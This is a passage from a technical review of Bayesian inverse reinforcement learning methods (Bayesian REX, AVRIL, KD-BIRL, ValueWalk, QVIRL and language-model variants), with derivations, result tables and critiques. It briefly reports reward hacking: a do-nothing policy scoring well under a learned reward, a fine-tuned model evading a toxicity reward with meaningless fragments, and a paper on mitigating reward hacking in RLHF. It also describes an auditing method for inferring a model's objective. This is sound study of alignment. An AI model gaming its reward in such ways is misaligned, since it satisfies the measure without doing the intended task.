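The posterior also covers only the last layer's weights. If the frozen features miss something relevant to the reward, no setting of those weights can represent it, and the posterior does not reveal the omission. When the network was trained without the ranking task, the resulting policies scored 0 in Enduro and less than 200 in Beam Rider.

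Even with good features, a learned reward may fit the rankings for the wrong reason. Better players survive longer, so a small reward for every step explains the rankings well. In Beam Rider, a policy that does nothing lasts until the emulator stops after almost 100,000 steps. Its true score was 0, but its average predicted value was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four partly trained policies. However, the fifth percentile of its predicted value under the posterior was −1,557, a clear sign that something was wrong.

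The same check gave misleading results in Breakout. A policy that never released the ball had a fifth percentile of 1.0 and scored 0, while the policy trained on the MAP reward had a fifth percentile of −370 and scored 401. The successful policy broke bricks that no demonstrator had reached, so the rankings provided little evidence about what it did. Adding a ranked recording of each policy and sampling again corrected both predictions.

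### AVRIL's objective, term by term

In *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chan and van der Schaar (2021) object that rankings are often unavailable. They wanted a method for hospital records, where nobody can test policies on patients or compute transition probabilities. Their method, AVRIL (approximate variational reward imitation learning), needs only recorded states and actions.

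AVRIL uses variational inference, which turns finding the posterior into an optimisation problem. A neural network called the encoder, with parameters φ, outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for the reward of each state, or of each state and action. These normal distributions together form an approximate posterior, q(R). The aim is to minimise its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true posterior, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Applying Bayes' rule to the definition of the divergence gives

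KL(q(R) ‖ P(R | D)) = log P(D) − { E[log P(D | R)] − KL(q(R) ‖ P(R)) },

where E is an average over rewards drawn from q. The term log P(D) does not depend on q, so minimising the left-hand side means maximising the expression in braces. That expression is called the evidence lower bound. It is high when rewards drawn from q explain the demonstrations and q stays close to the prior.

This removes P(D) but not the planning, because P(D | R) still requires the Q-values for every reward drawn from q. Chan and van der Schaar therefore train a second network, with parameters θ, that outputs a single set of Q-values, Q_θ. Left to itself, this network would learn to predict the expert's actions and ignore the reward. The Bellman equation provides the missing connection. If the expert takes action a in state s, arrives in s′ and then takes a′, the Q-values imply a reward of

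δ = Q_θ(s,a) − γ Q_θ(s′,a′)

for that step. AVRIL requires δ to be reasonably probable under the encoder's distribution for that reward. Turning this constraint into a penalty of strength λ gives the final objective, which both networks maximise together:

F = Σ [ log P_θ(a | s) − KL(q(R(s,a)) ‖ P(R(s,a))) + λ log q(δ) ], summing over all recorded steps

The first term, log P_θ(a | s), is the log of the usual softmax probability of the expert's action, with Q_θ in place of Q*. Maximising this term alone is behavioural cloning, which trains a classifier to copy the expert. Adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state leaves the term unchanged, so the term alone cannot determine the reward.

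For a standard normal prior, the KL term equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²). It is zero when the mean reward μ is 0 and the variance σ² is 1, and it grows as either moves away from those values. Chan and van der Schaar describe the term as encouraging sparse rewards, although a Gaussian prior encourages sparsity less than a Laplace prior does.

The last term can be written out as

λ log q(δ) = −λ (δ − μ)² / 2σ² − (λ/2) log(2πσ²).

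It pulls the encoder's mean and the reward implied by the Q-values together. Since it uses the expert's actual next action, it treats Q_θ as the value of the expert's policy rather than the optimal one.

Each update uses only a batch of recorded steps, and neither network requires a planning step. Chan and van der Schaar report training times of minutes.

### Why one set of Q-values makes the posterior too narrow

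AVRIL gains this speed by discarding much of the uncertainty. Each reward function has its own set of optimal Q-values, so uncertainty about the reward implies uncertainty about the Q-values, but AVRIL keeps only one set.

Suppose that, after the demonstrations, the cleaning robot's reward for staying at the dock is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the Q-value of staying is either 5 or 15. AVRIL estimates only one Q-value. If the estimate is 10, the implied reward is 1, and the encoder centres its distribution there. The objective does not account for 5 and 15 also being plausible.

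The width that AVRIL reports instead depends largely on λ. Take a recorded step with an implied reward of 0, and suppose the encoder can choose its mean and variance freely. The best mean is 0, and the terms that still depend on the variance are

−½(σ² − log σ²) − (λ/2) log σ².

They are highest at σ² = 1 − λ. The standard deviation is then 0.71 for λ = 0.5 and 0.32 for λ = 0.9. If λ is 1 or more, the objective keeps rising as the variance shrinks towards zero. A strong penalty therefore removes the uncertainty, while a weak one allows the reward and the policy to disagree.

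More data does not narrow the approximate posterior. If the data contained every recorded step 100 times, all three terms of the objective would be 100 times larger and the best variance would stay the same, whereas a true posterior would become narrower. In practice, the encoder's variance also depends on differences between the steps that follow the same action and on how the network generalizes across similar states.

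Bajgar and colleagues found that AVRIL's posterior was much narrower than the spread of exact samples for some states of a small grid. They add that one set of Q-values does not measure uncertainty about the policy, and methods for choosing the next demonstration need such a measure.

AVRIL can still separate familiar states from unfamiliar ones. Chan and van der Schaar tested it on a 10 by 10 grid with a reward of 1 in one corner and 0 elsewhere. The standard deviation of the inferred reward was low along the routes the expert used and high in most other places. The mean was highest in the correct corner, but two cells with a true reward of 0 had means of 0.8 and 0.5. The standard deviation was fairly high in both cells, which would have given a user some warning.

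### Control tasks and hospital records

Chan and van der Schaar tested AVRIL on three standard control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-jointed arm, and landing a spacecraft. The states in these problems consist of four, six and eight continuous numbers, respectively. They trained AVRIL and the methods they compared it with on 1, 3, 7, 10 or 15 trajectories, ran each learned policy for 300 episodes, and repeated the whole procedure ten times. AVRIL reached the demonstrator's level on all three tasks within 15 trajectories, though some methods designed only for imitation needed fewer.

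The medical test used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients, with one record per patient per day. The methods had to predict whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator or, in a harder version, which combination of ventilator and antibiotics they would choose. The table gives accuracy on patients held back from training and the AUC, a measure of ranking quality that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. EDM was the leading method for imitation from recorded data.

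| Method | Ventilator, accuracy | Ventilator, AUC | Both treatments, accuracy | Both treatments, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 87.3% | 0.916 | 70.0% | 0.864 |
| EDM | 88.2% | 0.920 | 71.6% | 0.873 |
| AVRIL | 89.1% | 0.917 | 75.4% | 0.884 |
| New policy trained on AVRIL's reward | 87.5% | 0.904 | 71.8% | 0.864 |

AVRIL was clearly more accurate than behavioural cloning on the harder task, by 5.4 points. However, these predictions come from the Q-network, so they mainly test imitation. The last row is a better test of the reward because it shows the accuracy of a new policy trained on that reward. This policy was about as accurate as the other imitation methods, which suggests that the reward contains useful information but does not explain most of AVRIL's lead.

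Nobody knows the doctors' true reward, so the records cannot show whether the posterior is correct. The learned reward for ventilating an otherwise average patient rises as blood oxygen falls, which makes medical sense. But a reward that depends on the action can merely reflect when doctors use ventilators. Chan and van der Schaar also fitted a linear reward that depends only on the patient's measurements, and blood pressure influenced it most.

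### Planning in advance for known rewards

Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) distrust likelihoods built on Q*, so their method, *KD-BIRL*, estimates the likelihood from examples. These come from several training tasks for which the observer knows the reward and has demonstrations from an expert who is optimal for it. In simulations, producing the demonstrations requires planning once per training task before inference begins. Mandyam and colleagues suggest that in a hospital, the rewards could come from the treatment goals in doctors' notes.

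To estimate how probable a state-action pair is under a new candidate reward R, the method looks at what experts did under similar rewards:

P(s,a | R) ≈ Σ K(distance from (s,a) to (sⱼ,aⱼ)) × K′(distance from R to Rⱼ) / Σ K′(distance from R to Rⱼ)

Both sums run over all the training observations j. K and K′ are kernels, bell-shaped functions that are large for small distances and fall towards zero for large ones. Suppose one training robot prefers the dock and is there in 90 per cent of its observations, while another prefers the hall and is at the dock in 10 per cent. If the candidate reward resembles the first robot's reward three times as much as the second's, the estimated chance of finding a robot with the candidate reward at the dock is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70 per cent.

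Once the training data exist, a sampler can evaluate any reward without planning. Mandyam and colleagues also prove that the posterior concentrates on rewards that predict the same behaviour as the true reward. The proof assumes that the numbers of training and test observations grow without limit and that the training rewards cover the space of possible rewards.

Their experiments are far from meeting that condition. With the kernels they used, the relative weight of two training rewards R₁ and R₂ depends on the candidate reward R only through the dot product R·(R₁ − R₂). On a 2 by 2 grid, the training rewards were (1,0,0,0) and (0,1,0,0), and the true reward was (0,0,0,1). The published likelihood therefore depends only on the difference between the candidate's rewards for the first two cells, and the posteriors for the other two cells' rewards should remain uniform. Mandyam and colleagues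 nevertheless report a posterior concentrated around the true reward, which the printed formula and these two training tasks cannot explain.

J training rewards can provide evidence about at most J − 1 independent combinations of the unknown rewards. On a 5 by 5 grid, with 25 unknown rewards and three training tasks, the posterior mean was correctly highest in the corner but wrong in some other cells. Covering every combination of 25 rewards at five levels each would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ training tasks, compared with 125 for three unknown weights.

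Mandyam and colleagues therefore use linear rewards with very few features for larger problems. On a 10 by 10 grid, the features were the agent's two coordinates. Their most realistic test was a simulator of patients with sepsis, with 46 measurements per state and 24 treatments. A neural network compressed each state and treatment into three features, leaving only three weights to infer from four training tasks.

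With fewer than 1,000 observations of the new expert, KD-BIRL lost less value than AVRIL in all four versions of the sepsis task. However, KD-BIRL also used the training tasks, which gave it much more information. A version of AVRIL with a prior based on those tasks received only a summary of them. The evaluation was also unequal, because Mandyam and colleagues trained new policies in the simulator for KD-BIRL's rewards but judged AVRIL by the policy it had learned from recordings.

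### AVRIL's objective for language models

*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applied AVRIL's objective to text. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and a demonstration is a complete sentence, including the prompt. Choosing a token adds it to the text, so the transition probabilities are known. AVRIL's two networks become small output layers on one language model. One gives a Q-value for every possible next token, and the other gives the mean and standard deviation of the reward at each step.

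The version for demonstrations, AVA-d, uses the same three terms as AVRIL. Another version, AVA-p, learns from pairs of texts in which people chose one and rejected the other. It also lowers the probability of the tokens in the rejected text and raises the final reward of the chosen text above that of the rejected one.

AVA-p departs further from Bayesian inference. Cai and colleagues derive the term log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the rejected texts, but replace it with −log p. The original term has almost no effect when texts are long. For a text of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, p is 10⁻²⁰ and log(1 − p) is practically zero, whereas −log p is about 46. The replacement can grow without limit as p falls.

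The experiments tested whether the learned reward was higher for the chosen text than for the rejected one. The baselines were the usual Bradley–Terry reward model and Preference Transformer, which also assigns rewards to intermediate steps. The table gives percentages for two small language models, GPT-2 and BART, on data about harmlessness, helpfulness and summaries.

| Method | Harmless, GPT-2 / BART | Helpful, GPT-2 / BART | Summary, GPT-2 / BART |
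|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 70.0 / 69.0 | 69.4 / 67.6 | 59.3 / 59.3 |
| Preference Transformer | 70.3 / 71.3 | 71.4 / 72.4 | 59.3 / 56.9 |
| AVA-p | 70.3 / 72.3 | 72.4 / 74.8 | 61.8 / 64.3 |
| AVA-d | 70.5 / 70.4 | 69.8 / 69.2 | 62.1 / 59.0 |

AVA-p beat both baselines in all six cases, by 0.01 to 5 points. AVA-d beat Bradley–Terry in five cases despite seeing only the chosen texts, which is more surprising if the scores are correct. But in five of the six cases, its score is identical to two decimal places to that of a variant of AVA-p with a different objective, which is hard to explain if the scores came from separate training runs.

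Better reward accuracy made little difference to the final language model. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 with the rewards and compared its answers with those of a version trained on Bradley–Terry rewards. On the helpfulness data, the AVA-p model won 1.8 per cent of comparisons, lost 1.0 per cent and tied the rest. On summaries, it won 18.5 per cent and lost 15.2 per cent.

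They also trained Llama 2 directly with their objectives, without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. On summaries, AVA-p then performed about as well as direct preference optimisation (DPO), the standard method of this kind, winning 44.9 per cent of comparisons and losing 44.1 per cent. The gains from demonstrations were larger. Against ordinary supervised fine-tuning, AVA-d won 58.1 per cent of comparisons and lost 34.7 per cent on general instructions, and won 47.0 per cent and lost 43.3 per cent on mathematics. It also did better on general instructions than DPO trained on preference pairs built from demonstrations, but tied with it on mathematics. None of these tests checks whether the reward's variance is accurate.

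Related work in 2026 usually either infers a posterior or learns from demonstrations, but not both. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) approximates a posterior within a reward model, but learns it from preferences. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) infers a distribution over the probability that people prefer one answer to another, not over reward functions. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) learns from demonstrations alone, using a few features of each response, but returns a single reward rather than a distribution.

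### Auditing what a language model was trained to do

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward posterior to examine a language model's objective. It treats the prompt as the state and the entire completion as one action. The episode ends after that action, so the action's Q-value equals its reward and no planning is needed.

For each prompt, they collect one completion from a model before it is trained to avoid toxic language and one from the same model afterwards. They assume that the trained model's completion is usually better under the objective they want to infer, and model these preferences with the Bradley–Terry likelihood. The reward is linear in features from the language model. The approximate posterior gives each weight an independent normal distribution, which tends to understate uncertainty when the weights are correlated.

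Bou and colleagues had trained the models themselves, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they could check the inferred reward against it. The inferred reward ranked the right completion first in 75.2 per cent of pairs for Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, and in 77.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 with eight billion. On helpfulness data, the figures were 72.5 and 72.9 per cent. These tests show that the method can partly recover a known objective, which is easier than discovering a hidden one.

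They also added irrelevant keywords to some prompts and tested whether an auditor could tell which completions came from those prompts. The variance of the inferred reward distinguished these completions with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.63 to 0.71 for the mean reward and 0.55 to 0.58 for the toxicity classifier. But a simple detector of unusual text might have worked about as well. With independent weights, the variance of a text's reward is the sum of σᵢ²φᵢ² over its features, which is a weighted squared distance from the average training text. Bou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and a standard measure of distance from the training data.

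In another experiment, they divided the data into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. For the smaller Llama model, the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances fell from −196 with one round to −897 with five. They call this a dramatic reduction in ambiguity, but if each of the model's 2,048 internal features has one weight, the typical variance fell only from 0.91 to 0.65. The larger model had a lower sum, −1,285, but it has 4,096 features, so on the same assumption its typical variance was higher, at 0.73.

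When Bou and colleagues fine-tuned the original model using the posterior mean reward from the first round, it avoided toxic words by producing meaningless fragments. With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the original classifier.

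## 2024 to 2026: inferring action values first

Bayesian REX and KD-BIRL avoid repeated planning by changing the likelihood, and AVRIL avoids it by learning a single set of Q-values. Two newer methods, ValueWalk and QVIRL, keep the softmax likelihood and infer a distribution over Q-values. They avoid planning by starting from candidate Q-values and calculating which reward would produce them.

### From action values back to rewards

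In the Bellman equation, the Q-value of an action depends on the Q-values that come after it. A planner that knows only the rewards therefore has to find all the Q-values together, by repeated improvement. Anyone who already has the Q-values can rearrange the equation and read off the reward:

R(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ Σ T(s,a,s′) V*(s′), summing over all next states s′,

where V*(s′) is the largest Q-value in s′. If an action has a Q-value of 5, the best Q-value in the next state averages 4, and γ is 0.9, then the reward is 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4.

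For the cleaning robot, the Q-values in the hall are 8.1 for staying and 9 for moving. At the dock, they are 10 for staying and 9.1 for moving. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from each Q-value gives a reward of 0 for both actions in the hall (8.1 − 0.9 × 9 and 9 − 0.9 × 10) and 1 for both actions at the dock (10 − 0.9 × 10 and 9.1 − 0.9 × 9).

Every table of Q-values satisfies the Bellman equation for the reward that the subtraction gives, so it is the optimal table for that reward and for no other. A sampler can therefore propose any Q-values. If the reward depends only on the state, however, most tables are invalid because they would give two actions in the same state different rewards. The sampler then proposes one value per state and computes R(s) as V*(s) minus γ times the expected next value under the best action.

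The step is older than these methods. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) used it with the softened values of the maximum-entropy model. It fits a single Q-function to the demonstrations, then uses the softmax to get a policy and the subtraction to get a reward. Garg and colleagues credit still earlier work with a similar step. AVRIL also uses the subtraction, and Chan and van der Schaar describe AVRIL as a policy-learning method regularised by the reward that its Q-values imply. But both methods produce only one Q-function, so they don't measure how uncertain the Q-values are.

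### ValueWalk

The sampler that Bajgar and colleagues introduced in 2024 walks through the space of Q-values. Each step has four parts:

1. Propose new Q-values for all states and actions.
2. Compute the rewards by subtraction.
3. Compute the prior from the rewards and the likelihood from the Q-values.
4. Accept or reject the proposal by the usual ratio, and store the rewards along with the Q-values.

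PolicyWalk needs a planning step between proposing a reward and computing its likelihood. ValueWalk needs only a multiplication by a table of transition probabilities.

The prior requires a correction, because it is a density over rewards and the walk takes place among Q-values. Write P for the table of probabilities that one state-action pair leads to another when the agent chooses the best next action, and I for the identity matrix. The rewards are then (I − γP)Q, and the prior density of a set of Q-values is

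P_Q(Q) = P_R((I − γP)Q) × det(I − γP).

The determinant measures how much the subtraction stretches or compresses volumes. For the cleaning robot, it is the factor of 0.1 or 0.01 that can move the posterior's peak. Without it, the sampler would give ten times too much weight to rewards under which the robot should stay put in both rooms, relative to rewards under which it should go to the dock.

ValueWalk has to recompute the determinant only when the optimal policy changes. Bajgar and colleagues also found that leaving it out made no significant difference to the samples in practice. This is expected if the demonstrations leave little doubt about the optimal policy, because the determinant is constant for a given policy. Leaving it out is riskier when there are very few demonstrations.

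They prove that if the walk over Q-values satisfies the balance condition for their posterior, so does the accompanying walk over rewards. In the long run, the stored rewards are therefore samples from the exact posterior. Their implementation replaces the maximum over next actions with a softmax, which is differentiable everywhere. The determinant formula is exact only for the maximum, but the error vanishes as the softmax becomes sharper.

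ValueWalk needs the slope of the posterior for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This sampler treats the current Q-values as the position of a ball, gives the ball a random push, and follows its path over a landscape that is low where the posterior is high. ValueWalk ends each path when it starts to turn back on itself. This produces proposals that are far from the current Q-values but still have a good chance of acceptance. The slope is easy to compute because calculating the prior and likelihood from Q-values requires no planning.

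### How much time the reversal saves

ValueWalk makes longer moves than PolicyWalk and reverses the calculation. The Hamiltonian version of PolicyWalk has only the longer moves, so comparing all three methods shows how many times faster each change made the sampling.

| States | ValueWalk, seconds per effective sample | Speed-up from longer moves | Speed-up from the reversal | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
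| 9 | 0.20 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 36 | 0.71 | 2.2 | 5.9 | 12.7 |
| 144 | 0.77 | 13.4 | 23.9 | 320 |

Both changes helped more as the grid grew. On the largest grid, ValueWalk would take about 13 minutes to produce a thousand effective samples, compared with almost three days for PolicyWalk.

ValueWalk's time hardly changed between 36 and 144 states. It must eventually grow, because the method's tables grow with the square of the number of states and computing a determinant takes about |S|³ operations. At 144 states, the determinant takes only about three million operations, so fixed software overhead probably accounts for most of the 0.77 seconds.

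On the smallest grid, a statistical test found no significant difference between the rewards sampled by PolicyWalk and those sampled by the faster ValueWalk in any of the nine cells.

### The obstacle that AVRIL missed

That smallest grid is the 3 by 3 grid on which an expert walks around a cell with a reward of −30, and AVRIL is the model-free method that failed to detect the cell. AVRIL's objective has a group of terms for each recorded step. The expert never entered the cell, so the cell's reward appears in none of these terms, and AVRIL never updates that reward's mean or variance.

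An observer who knows where each action leads can reason about the route the expert did not take. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the reward is 10 at the goal, x at the obstacle and 0 in every other cell. From the start, the route through the obstacle is worth 0.9x + 8.1 and the detour is worth 6.56, so an expert who prefers the detour must think that x is below −1.7. ValueWalk makes this inference automatically, because its likelihood includes the Q-value of the first step towards the obstacle, and the Bellman equation ties that Q-value to the obstacle's reward.

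The advantage comes from the transition probabilities, not the reversal. Bajgar and colleagues note that ValueWalk would have the same fault without a model of the environment.

Giving AVRIL such a model corrects its estimate for the obstacle, but not the shape of its posterior. In the exact samples, the obstacle's reward is strongly skewed, and the rewards of different cells depend on each other. For example, the goal's reward can be slightly negative, but only if other rewards are negative too, so that the expert heads there to escape further losses. AVRIL's independent normal distributions cannot represent the skew or the dependence.

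### Continuous states and their cost

When states are continuous, ValueWalk represents the Q-function with a small neural network and samples the network's weights. For each proposed set of weights, it computes Q-values in the demonstrated states to get the likelihood. It also computes rewards at a chosen set of evaluation points and scores them under a Gaussian-process prior. It can estimate the next state's value using either next states drawn from a simulator or the recorded next state.

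This version loses part of the guarantee. The published algorithm does not include a determinant, and adding one is not simple because the number of weights generally differs from the number of evaluation points. The samples therefore come from a posterior that depends on how the network is built as well as on the stated prior over rewards.

Bajgar and colleagues tested ValueWalk on the same three control problems as AVRIL, with the same demonstrations and using only recorded transitions. ValueWalk reached the expert's level with fewer trajectories than AVRIL, though both were close to it with 15. As the number of demonstrations grew, ValueWalk predicted held-out expert actions better and became more certain of its predictions, as a Bayesian method should, while AVRIL often became less certain. In the spacecraft landing task, which has four actions, AVRIL's average log probability for the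 expert's action was about −10 with one demonstration, equivalent to a probability of about one in 22,000.

ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours on a graphics card, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes. ValueWalk's networks were also smaller, with one hidden layer of 8 units for balancing the pole and two layers of 24 for the spacecraft, whereas AVRIL used two layers of 64 for every task. If the spacecraft network takes the eight measurements and returns one Q-value per action, it has 916 weights, compared with about 5,000 for AVRIL's. Shrinking AVRIL's network did not improve its results, so the difference in size does not explain why ValueWalk did better. However, the small networks indicate that ValueWalk's sampler is far from handling images.

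Bajgar and colleagues also suggested using such a slow but accurate method to check faster approximations, and they did so two years later.

### QVIRL: a normal distribution over Q-values

Bajgar and colleagues presented Q-based variational IRL (QVIRL) at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2026. Like AVRIL, it uses variational inference instead of sampling, but it first approximates the posterior over Q-values and then derives the posterior over rewards from it.

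In continuous environments, QVIRL uses a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs a mean and standard deviation for the Q-value, along with an embedding, which is a short list of numbers. The closer two embeddings are, the more strongly their Q-values are correlated. These outputs define a joint normal distribution over any set of Q-values. On small grids, QVIRL stores the means and covariances directly.

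The correlations are essential. In the example used against AVRIL, the robot's reward for staying at the dock had a standard deviation of 0.5, and the Q-value of staying had one of 5. The reward equals the Q-value minus 0.9 times the value of the next state, which is the dock again. Because the Q-value and the next state's value are the same unknown number, the reward is 0.1 times that number, and its standard deviation is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Treating the two values as independent would give 6.7.

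The difference between two jointly normal variables is normal, but the value of the next state is a maximum over action values, and the maximum of normal variables is not normal. QVIRL approximates this maximum with a method that Charles Clark published in 1961. The mean and variance of the larger of two jointly normal variables have exact formulas. Clark's method treats the larger one as normal, applies the same formulas to it and the third variable, and repeats this for the remaining actions.

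Suppose that in the next state two actions have independent Q-values, each with mean 4 and standard deviation 1. The larger of the two has mean 4.56 and standard deviation 0.83. If the current Q-value has mean 5 and the discount factor is 0.9, the mean reward is 5 − 0.9 × 4.56 ≈ 0.89. A simpler option, which Bajgar and colleagues call max-mean, uses the distribution of the action with the highest mean. It would value the next state at 4 and overestimate the mean reward as 1.4. This error disappears when one action is clearly best. In their test on a 3 by 3 grid, max-mean overestimated the reward in two cells where the best next action was uncertain and was accurate elsewhere. They recommend that anyone reimplementing QVIRL start with max-mean.

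### The likelihood and the loss

The probability of an observed action is now the softmax averaged over all the Q-values that the posterior considers possible. This average has no known exact formula, so QVIRL uses an approximation. For two actions, it is

P(a | s) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−βm / √(1 + 3β²v/π²))),

where m is the difference between the mean Q-values and v is the variance of the difference between the Q-values. Each further action adds a term of the same form to the denominator. With β = 2 and m = 1, an observer who is certain of the Q-values expects the better action 88 per cent of the time. If both Q-values have a standard deviation of 1 and are independent, the figure falls to 75 per cent. If they are perfectly correlated it returns to 88 per cent, because the observer is then sure of the difference, which is all that matters to the expert's choice.

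Training minimises

−Σ log P(a | s) + KL(q(R) ‖ P(R)).

The first term is small when the posterior predicts the demonstrations, and the second is small when the implied distribution of rewards, q(R), stays close to the prior. On a grid, the second term covers every state and action, including those the expert avoided. QVIRL computes the rewards from the Q-values by subtraction, so it does not need the penalty that AVRIL uses to keep the two consistent.

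This loss resembles the evidence lower bound, but at each step it takes the log of the average probability, whereas the bound averages the log probability. The difference matters when the same choice recurs many times. Suppose an expert repeatedly chooses between two actions that each end the episode, and picks the first 75 per cent of the time. With β = 1, the first action's reward must be 1.10 higher to explain that rate, and an exact posterior narrows around that figure as observations accumulate. QVIRL's distribution need not narrow, because a wide distribution with a somewhat higher mean also predicts 75 per cent and lies closer to the prior. If the prior for the difference in reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, minimising the loss gives a mean of 1.51 and a standard deviation of 1.71, even with unlimited data.

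Bajgar and colleagues also tried training with random samples of Q-values instead of the approximate formula. This made training slow and unstable, and they could not get competitive results with it on any of their tests.

### Checking the posterior on 100 grids

To measure the quality of the approximation, Bajgar and colleagues generated 100 random 8 by 8 grids. They drew each cell's reward from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3, and used the same distribution as the prior. A simulated expert with β = 2 gave five demonstrations of at most five steps on each grid. For comparison, they used ValueWalk to draw 5,000 samples from the exact posterior. They also gave AVRIL the transition probabilities, and set its penalty strength λ to the value that brought it closest to ValueWalk's posterior on ten other grids.

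| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| True reward inside 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probability inside 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Log density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Return of the policy for the mean reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

The distance in the first row is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the last row, a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100.

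AVRIL's 90 per cent intervals contain the true reward only about half the time, so its posterior is badly overconfident. QVIRL's intervals have almost exactly the right coverage, but intervals taken from the prior, without using the demonstrations, would too, so correct coverage alone doesn't show that a method has learned much from them. If the printed log density is an average per cell, the prior alone would score −2.52, and even the exact posterior improves on that by only 0.09, because 25 observed steps provide little information about the individual rewards of 64 cells.

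The distance from ValueWalk and the returns are therefore more informative. Planning with QVIRL's mean reward gives a return of 70.8, nearly as much as planning with the exact posterior mean, so the approximation keeps most of the information in the demonstrations. The policy from AVRIL's mean reward does worse than acting at random.

QVIRL is less accurate about extreme cases. Bajgar and colleagues also computed cautious policies, which maximise the average return in the worst tenth of cases, and evaluated them under ValueWalk's posterior. ValueWalk's cautious policy raised this average from 59.9 to 62.1. QVIRL's cautious policy reached 49.7, practically the same as the 49.0 of its ordinary policy.

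A second 3 by 3 grid shows how hard AVRIL's λ is to set. The prior had a standard deviation of 66, and the exact posterior was nearly as wide in most cells. With λ = 0.1, AVRIL's posterior was essentially the prior. With λ = 0.2, its standard deviation fell below 0.2 in five of the nine cells, and in those five it should have been between 40 and 64. With λ = 0.5, it fell below 0.001 in eight cells. QVIRL roughly matched the means and variances of the exact samples, but its reward distributions are always symmetrical, so it could not reproduce the noticeable skew in several of the exact ones.

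### Landers, motorways and Atari

The remaining tests measure performance, because larger problems have no exact posterior to compare with. Lunar Lander is the spacecraft task from the earlier comparisons. In Highway, the agent drives among other cars, and 25 numbers describe its own position and speed and those of the four nearest vehicles. QVIRL needed fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, IQ-Learn or behavioural cloning to reach roughly the expert's level, and its results varied less from run to run. With 15 trajectories in Lunar Lander and three in Highway, all the methods reached that level. QVIRL's advantage is greatest when data are scarce, which is when averaging over uncertain Q-values should help most.

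The hardest test used the screen images of two Atari games. Each state consisted of four successive images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Following the procedure of Garg and colleagues, every method learned from 20 demonstrations by a nearly optimal expert program. The table gives average game scores with standard errors, and the log probability of the expert's actions in five demonstrations held out from training.

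| Method | Pong, score | Pong, log probability | Space Invaders, score | Space Invaders, log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 ± 0.8 | −14.8 | 597 ± 48 | −18.7 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 ± 0.2 | −12.4 | 740 ± 31 | −9.0 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 ± 9.7 | −8.8 | 658 ± 34 | −18.6 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 ± 0.6 | −2.1 | 701 ± 42 | −5.2 |

QVIRL scored slightly below IQ-Learn in both games, but the differences are within the margin of error, so it adds a posterior without a clear loss of performance. Pong barely distinguishes the methods, since behavioural cloning, which does not use rewards, also scored 19.1.

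QVIRL has by far the best log probabilities, but they are not good in absolute terms. Both games normally have six actions, and a predictor that gave each action the same probability would score −1.8. If the printed figures are averages per action, QVIRL scored lower than that in both games, so it must often have been confident in an action that the expert did not take. A program can still play well if the actions it wrongly predicts are about as good as the expert's. But the result gives no reason to assume that the good calibration on small grids carries over to images.

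QVIRL took between 2 and 15 minutes to train on a single processor core for every task except the Atari games. Pong took about 90 minutes on a graphics card and Space Invaders about seven hours. QVIRL's training time is much closer to AVRIL's than to ValueWalk's, although the machines and some of the tasks differ.

### First from pixels?

QVIRL's abstract describes it as the first Bayesian IRL method to demonstrate training from raw pixels. In 2020, Brown and colleagues had already used Bayesian REX to infer a posterior over rewards for five Atari games, including Space Invaders. QVIRL's claim holds only if Bayesian IRL means inference from the expert's actions. Bayesian REX learned from rankings of whole recordings, and its posterior covered only the last layer of a frozen network. QVIRL needs no rankings, uses the softmax likelihood introduced in 2007, and trains its image network together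 with the posterior.

The game scores do not show which approach is better. In Space Invaders, Bayesian REX averaged 1,119 with its posterior mean reward, compared with 701 for QVIRL, but Bayesian REX started from much weaker demonstrations and then trained a new policy by playing the game.

QVIRL's prior for images also required a good deal of manual design. It assumes that two situations have similar rewards if their images match in small patches, in movement between frames and in overall layout. Bajgar and colleagues set the weights of these comparisons separately for each game and described the actions by hand. The method therefore still needs someone to choose what makes two screens similar, much as the early methods needed someone to choose the reward's features in advance.

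### Choosing the next demonstration

Most methods for choosing the next demonstration require an estimate of uncertainty about Q-values or policies, which AVRIL does not provide. QVIRL provides it directly, while ValueWalk does so only with heavy computation. The test of QVIRL used a rule from *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which picks the starting state whose demonstration is expected to reveal the most about the reward. The rule's inventors had previously tried it only in finite state spaces.

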